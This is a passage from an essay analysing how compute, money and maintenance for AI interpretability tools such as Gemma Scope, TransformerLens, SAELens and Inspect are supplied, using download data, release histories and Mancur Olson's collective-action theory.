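| Cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B | 210 | Anthropic's estimate |
| Jacobian lens for a 397-billion-parameter model | 8 | An outside reviewer's run, on H200s |

The first Gemma Scope used far more compute than the other trained components compared here, and Gemma Scope 2 must have used even more. If compute grew fivefold, as the stored data did, Gemma Scope 2 took around 200,000 GPU-hours. Google DeepMind has therefore supplied most of the compute for trained components.

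Training is a one-off expense, while somebody has to pay for hosting every day. The eight H200s in NDIF's large server provide 8 × 8,760 = 70,080 GPU-hours a year, more than it took to train the first Gemma Scope. Some of that time must go unused, and NDIF doesn't publish how much. Even so, over the four years of the grant, public money will have bought computing on a similar scale to Google's contribution.

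The developers' contribution looks smaller when measured in money. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the GPUs for the first Gemma Scope would cost about $125,000, roughly the cost of two years of Bryce Meyer's work on TransformerLens. This estimate leaves out storage for more than 20 million gigabytes, failed runs and the salaries of DeepMind's team, so the real cost was certainly much higher, though nobody outside Google knows by how much. The largest published sum for a tool in the table is the US government's $9 million for NDIF.

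### Downloads

Researchers install most of the libraries from PyPI, which records every download. DepScope's *inspect_ai* (2026) and the same directory's pages on three other packages give weekly figures for the spring of 2026:

| Package | Downloads in a week | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 826,868 | 29 April |
| TransformerLens | 19,350 | 30 April |
| SAELens | 18,241 | 1 May |
| NNsight | 6,807 | 30 April |

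Independent groups maintain all four. The figures understate how much developers supply of what people use, because developers mostly publish their contributions elsewhere. Gemma Scope's weights are on Hugging Face, where Google's landing page for the second collection displays no download count. OpenAI and Anthropic put most of their research code on GitHub. The circuit-tracer package on PyPI comes from an outsider's copy, so its download count excludes anyone who installs the library from Decode Research's repository.

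The gap in downloads between Inspect and the rest is also much larger than any gap in the number of users. Many software projects test each code change by reinstalling everything on a fresh machine, so an organization that runs Inspect this way could download it thousands of times a week. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* (2026) includes these automated downloads in its count. The total had reached 115.5 million by September, with 3.7 million in the previous 30 days. DepScope's April figure is equivalent to 3.5 million over 30 days, so Inspect's use seems to have been fairly steady.

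Frequent releases also raise download counts. Some organizations keep a mirror, a complete copy of PyPI, and according to PyPI Stats these mirrors download every new version of every package. Inspect's version number rose from 0.3.214 to 0.3.271 between 29 April and 26 September, or about one release every two or three days. Download counts can also miss installations. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* warns that installers keep local copies of packages, so a second installation on the same machine may not be counted.

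According to DepScope's *sae-lens* (2026), SAELens depends on TransformerLens, so installing SAELens on a new machine normally downloads both and raises TransformerLens's figure. The 18,241 downloads of SAELens could in principle account for 94% of the 19,350 that DepScope recorded for TransformerLens. The true overlap must be smaller, but adding the two figures would count many people twice.

Download counts can also leave out almost all of a tool's users. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* recorded 16,800 downloads a month for SAELens and 194 for dictionary-learning, an independent library for training SAEs. The two were much closer in GitHub stars, with 313 and 253. Dictionary-learning had been on PyPI for only two months, so most of its users had presumably copied the code straight from GitHub. Download counts also leave out people who use Neuronpedia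 in a browser, because they don't install anything.

Changes over time are easier to interpret within one package. A year after that count, SAELens had more downloads in a week than it used to have in a month. The two figures come from different services, which may treat mirrors differently, but that probably doesn't fully explain a more than fourfold rise.

### Citations and surveys

Citations would show whether a tool contributed to published research, but they are biased towards new methods because researchers cite the paper that introduced an idea and often forget the software that ran it. Even a careful citation of the software may leave out some of its maintainers. The suggested citation for TransformerLens names Nanda and Joseph Bloom, its first two maintainers, but not Meyer or Larson. The one for Neuronpedia names only Johnny Lin.

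The available totals aren't comparable either. NDIF counts papers that used its tools, but the nearest equivalent for TransformerLens is a count of public code repositories, many of which may never have led to a paper.

Nobody appears to have published a survey of which tools interpretability papers use. Northeastern's survey comes closest, but it recorded model sizes, not software. A fairly small project would answer much of the question by searching the papers' public code for the lines that load each library.

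### Who made the latest releases

The clearest result is that no frontier developer now maintains any of the six libraries in the comparison, which researchers install and need to keep up to date. These libraries are TransformerLens, NNsight, SAELens, circuit-tracer, Inspect and Petri.

The independent maintainers also release new versions often. DepScope recorded NNsight 0.6.3 as the latest version in late April, and Northeastern's team released 0.8.4 in November. TransformerLens 3.1.0 followed version 3.0 within two weeks, and Decode Research had released 239 versions of SAELens by 1 May.

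Developers still contribute in smaller ways, by adding to Inspect and, in Anthropic's case, giving money to Neuronpedia. Larson's use of Claude to work on TransformerLens doesn't count as a contribution from Anthropic, since he is a paying customer.

Large companies would account for a much larger share of the maintenance if the count included all the software that the specialist tools depend on. NNsight and TransformerLens both need PyTorch, a general library for training and running neural networks that Meta created and later handed to a foundation. Large companies have paid for a great deal of work on PyTorch, and interpretability benefits from it almost incidentally.

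### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that when a whole group can use something whether or not its members contribute, and the members are unequal, the one who gains most tends to bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

Suppose a tool costs $C$ to supply and is worth $V$ to all its users together, and user $i$ gets a fraction $F_i$ of that benefit. This user comes out ahead even after paying for everything alone if

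$$F_i V > C$$

Suppose the tool costs 10 and is worth 30 to one large company and 1 to each of 20 university groups, so the total benefit is 50. The company will supply the tool even if nobody helps, and the universities then have no reason to contribute. The company pays the whole cost and gets 60% of the benefit. Olson and Richard Zeckhauser made a similar argument about NATO in 1966, when the United States spent a larger share of its income on defence than most of its smaller allies.

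Now suppose the company has a private tool that does the same job, so the public one is worth only 2 to the company. The total benefit is 22, still more than double the cost, but no single user gains more than 10. Nobody will supply the tool unless the users pool their money or somebody pays for other reasons.

The trained dictionaries fit the first situation quite well. Google makes more of the models on Neuronpedia than anyone else, so it has the most to gain from outsiders finding out how they work. It paid for the most expensive dictionaries, and others used them for free. Anthropic, a competitor, benefited because its fellows could start circuit-tracer with DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B.

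OpenAI and Anthropic could have afforded similar collections, so size alone can't explain this. The difference may be that they gain little from public versions, since their main models are closed and they study those models with private tools. Google's main models are closed too, but it also has a large family of open ones.

Upkeep is a serious problem for Olson's argument. At least one company probably gained $60,000 or more from TransformerLens, which is what a year of Meyer's work would have cost. Yet the first known funding for Meyer's work came from Nanda personally. When several large companies benefit, each can hope that another will pay.

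Olson also thought people often contribute to a shared good because of selective incentives, which are rewards that only contributors receive. A researcher who publishes a new method gets a paper, attention and perhaps a job offer, while someone who repairs the loading code for an old model gets much less. This would explain why companies and fellows keep producing new methods while maintenance falls to a few people who care about it or are paid to do it.

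The public grants fit Olson's theory as a whole more easily than they fit his claim about the largest beneficiary. Olson held that large groups usually need some form of compulsion, and taxes are the standard example. Taxes fund both NDIF and Inspect, which also help organizations that did not pay for them. UK AISI quotes Apollo Research as saying that Inspect has "features which would take us months to build ourselves".

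This evidence doesn't test Olson's claim precisely, because "disproportionate" means out of proportion to the benefit, and nobody has measured how much each group gains from these tools. It suggests that Olson was right about the expensive dictionaries but wrong, at least in this field, about the inexpensive, ongoing work of maintaining software.

### The developers' reasons

The companies give public-spirited reasons for their releases, usually in a sentence or two. Anthropic said it released circuit-tracer to let anyone build on its research. McDougall and colleagues at DeepMind are more specific, citing the good outside research done with the first collection and the chance to study more complex and potentially harmful behaviour in newer models.

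When UK AISI launched Inspect Evals, it pointed to the lack of shared measurement standards. A government that has to assess many companies' models has a direct use for such standards.

The developers are probably sincere about their reasons, but they don't mention some likely benefits to themselves. Outsiders who study Gemma do free research on a Google product. A popular tool makes the company behind it more attractive to new researchers, and people who have trained on a company's methods are easier to hire. Goodfire was more open about its commercial interest, noting that the SAEs it gave away also powered its paid service.

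Safety is a good reason for large developers to release tools, but protecting their closed models is also a good reason to withhold some. Public spirit therefore explains why they release tools better than it explains why they withhold others.

### Whose questions outsiders study

Free SAEs may also shape what outsiders choose to study. A student with one GPU can start immediately on Gemma with DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, but would need weeks of preparation for a model without any. The student is therefore likely to choose Gemma, and to choose SAEs over a method that has no ready-made files. AxBench, the Stanford study of steering, was built around Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope.

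DeepMind suggests research problems as well as supplying files. McDougall and colleagues list 22 open problems that the second collection might help with. One is to work out how Gemma 3 4B adds numbers, and whether its method resembles the one Anthropic found in Claude. An outsider working on this would use Google's dictionaries on Google's model to check Anthropic's result. These suggestions are helpful, and newcomers will give them a lot of weight because they come from DeepMind.

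But the files have made it easier to criticize their makers. AxBench used DeepMind's SAEs to show that they steer models badly. In four of the 22 problems, the task for outsiders is to look for faults in SAEs, for example by testing them against simpler methods. DeepMind itself has also reported negative results on SAEs.

Of the fourteen independent releases on Neuronpedia that name a model in their titles, only one is for Gemma. The rest are for Llama, Qwen, Olmo, gpt-oss, GPT-2 and Pythia, which gives users a choice and doesn't suggest that the makers simply follow the companies. People who train SAEs have a reason to avoid models that already have them, so this is evidence about makers and not about the larger number of people who only use SAEs.

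It is harder to avoid depending on the companies' models. An outsider who distrusts DeepMind's SAEs can train new ones, but training a new language model costs far more. Google and Alibaba made 30 of the 40 models on Neuronpedia, and a result that holds in both Gemma and Qwen could still reflect properties common to large companies' models. Repeating the experiment on one of Ai2's Olmo models would be an easy way to check. Chanin and Bartosz Cywinski have already put SAEs for two of them on Neuronpedia.
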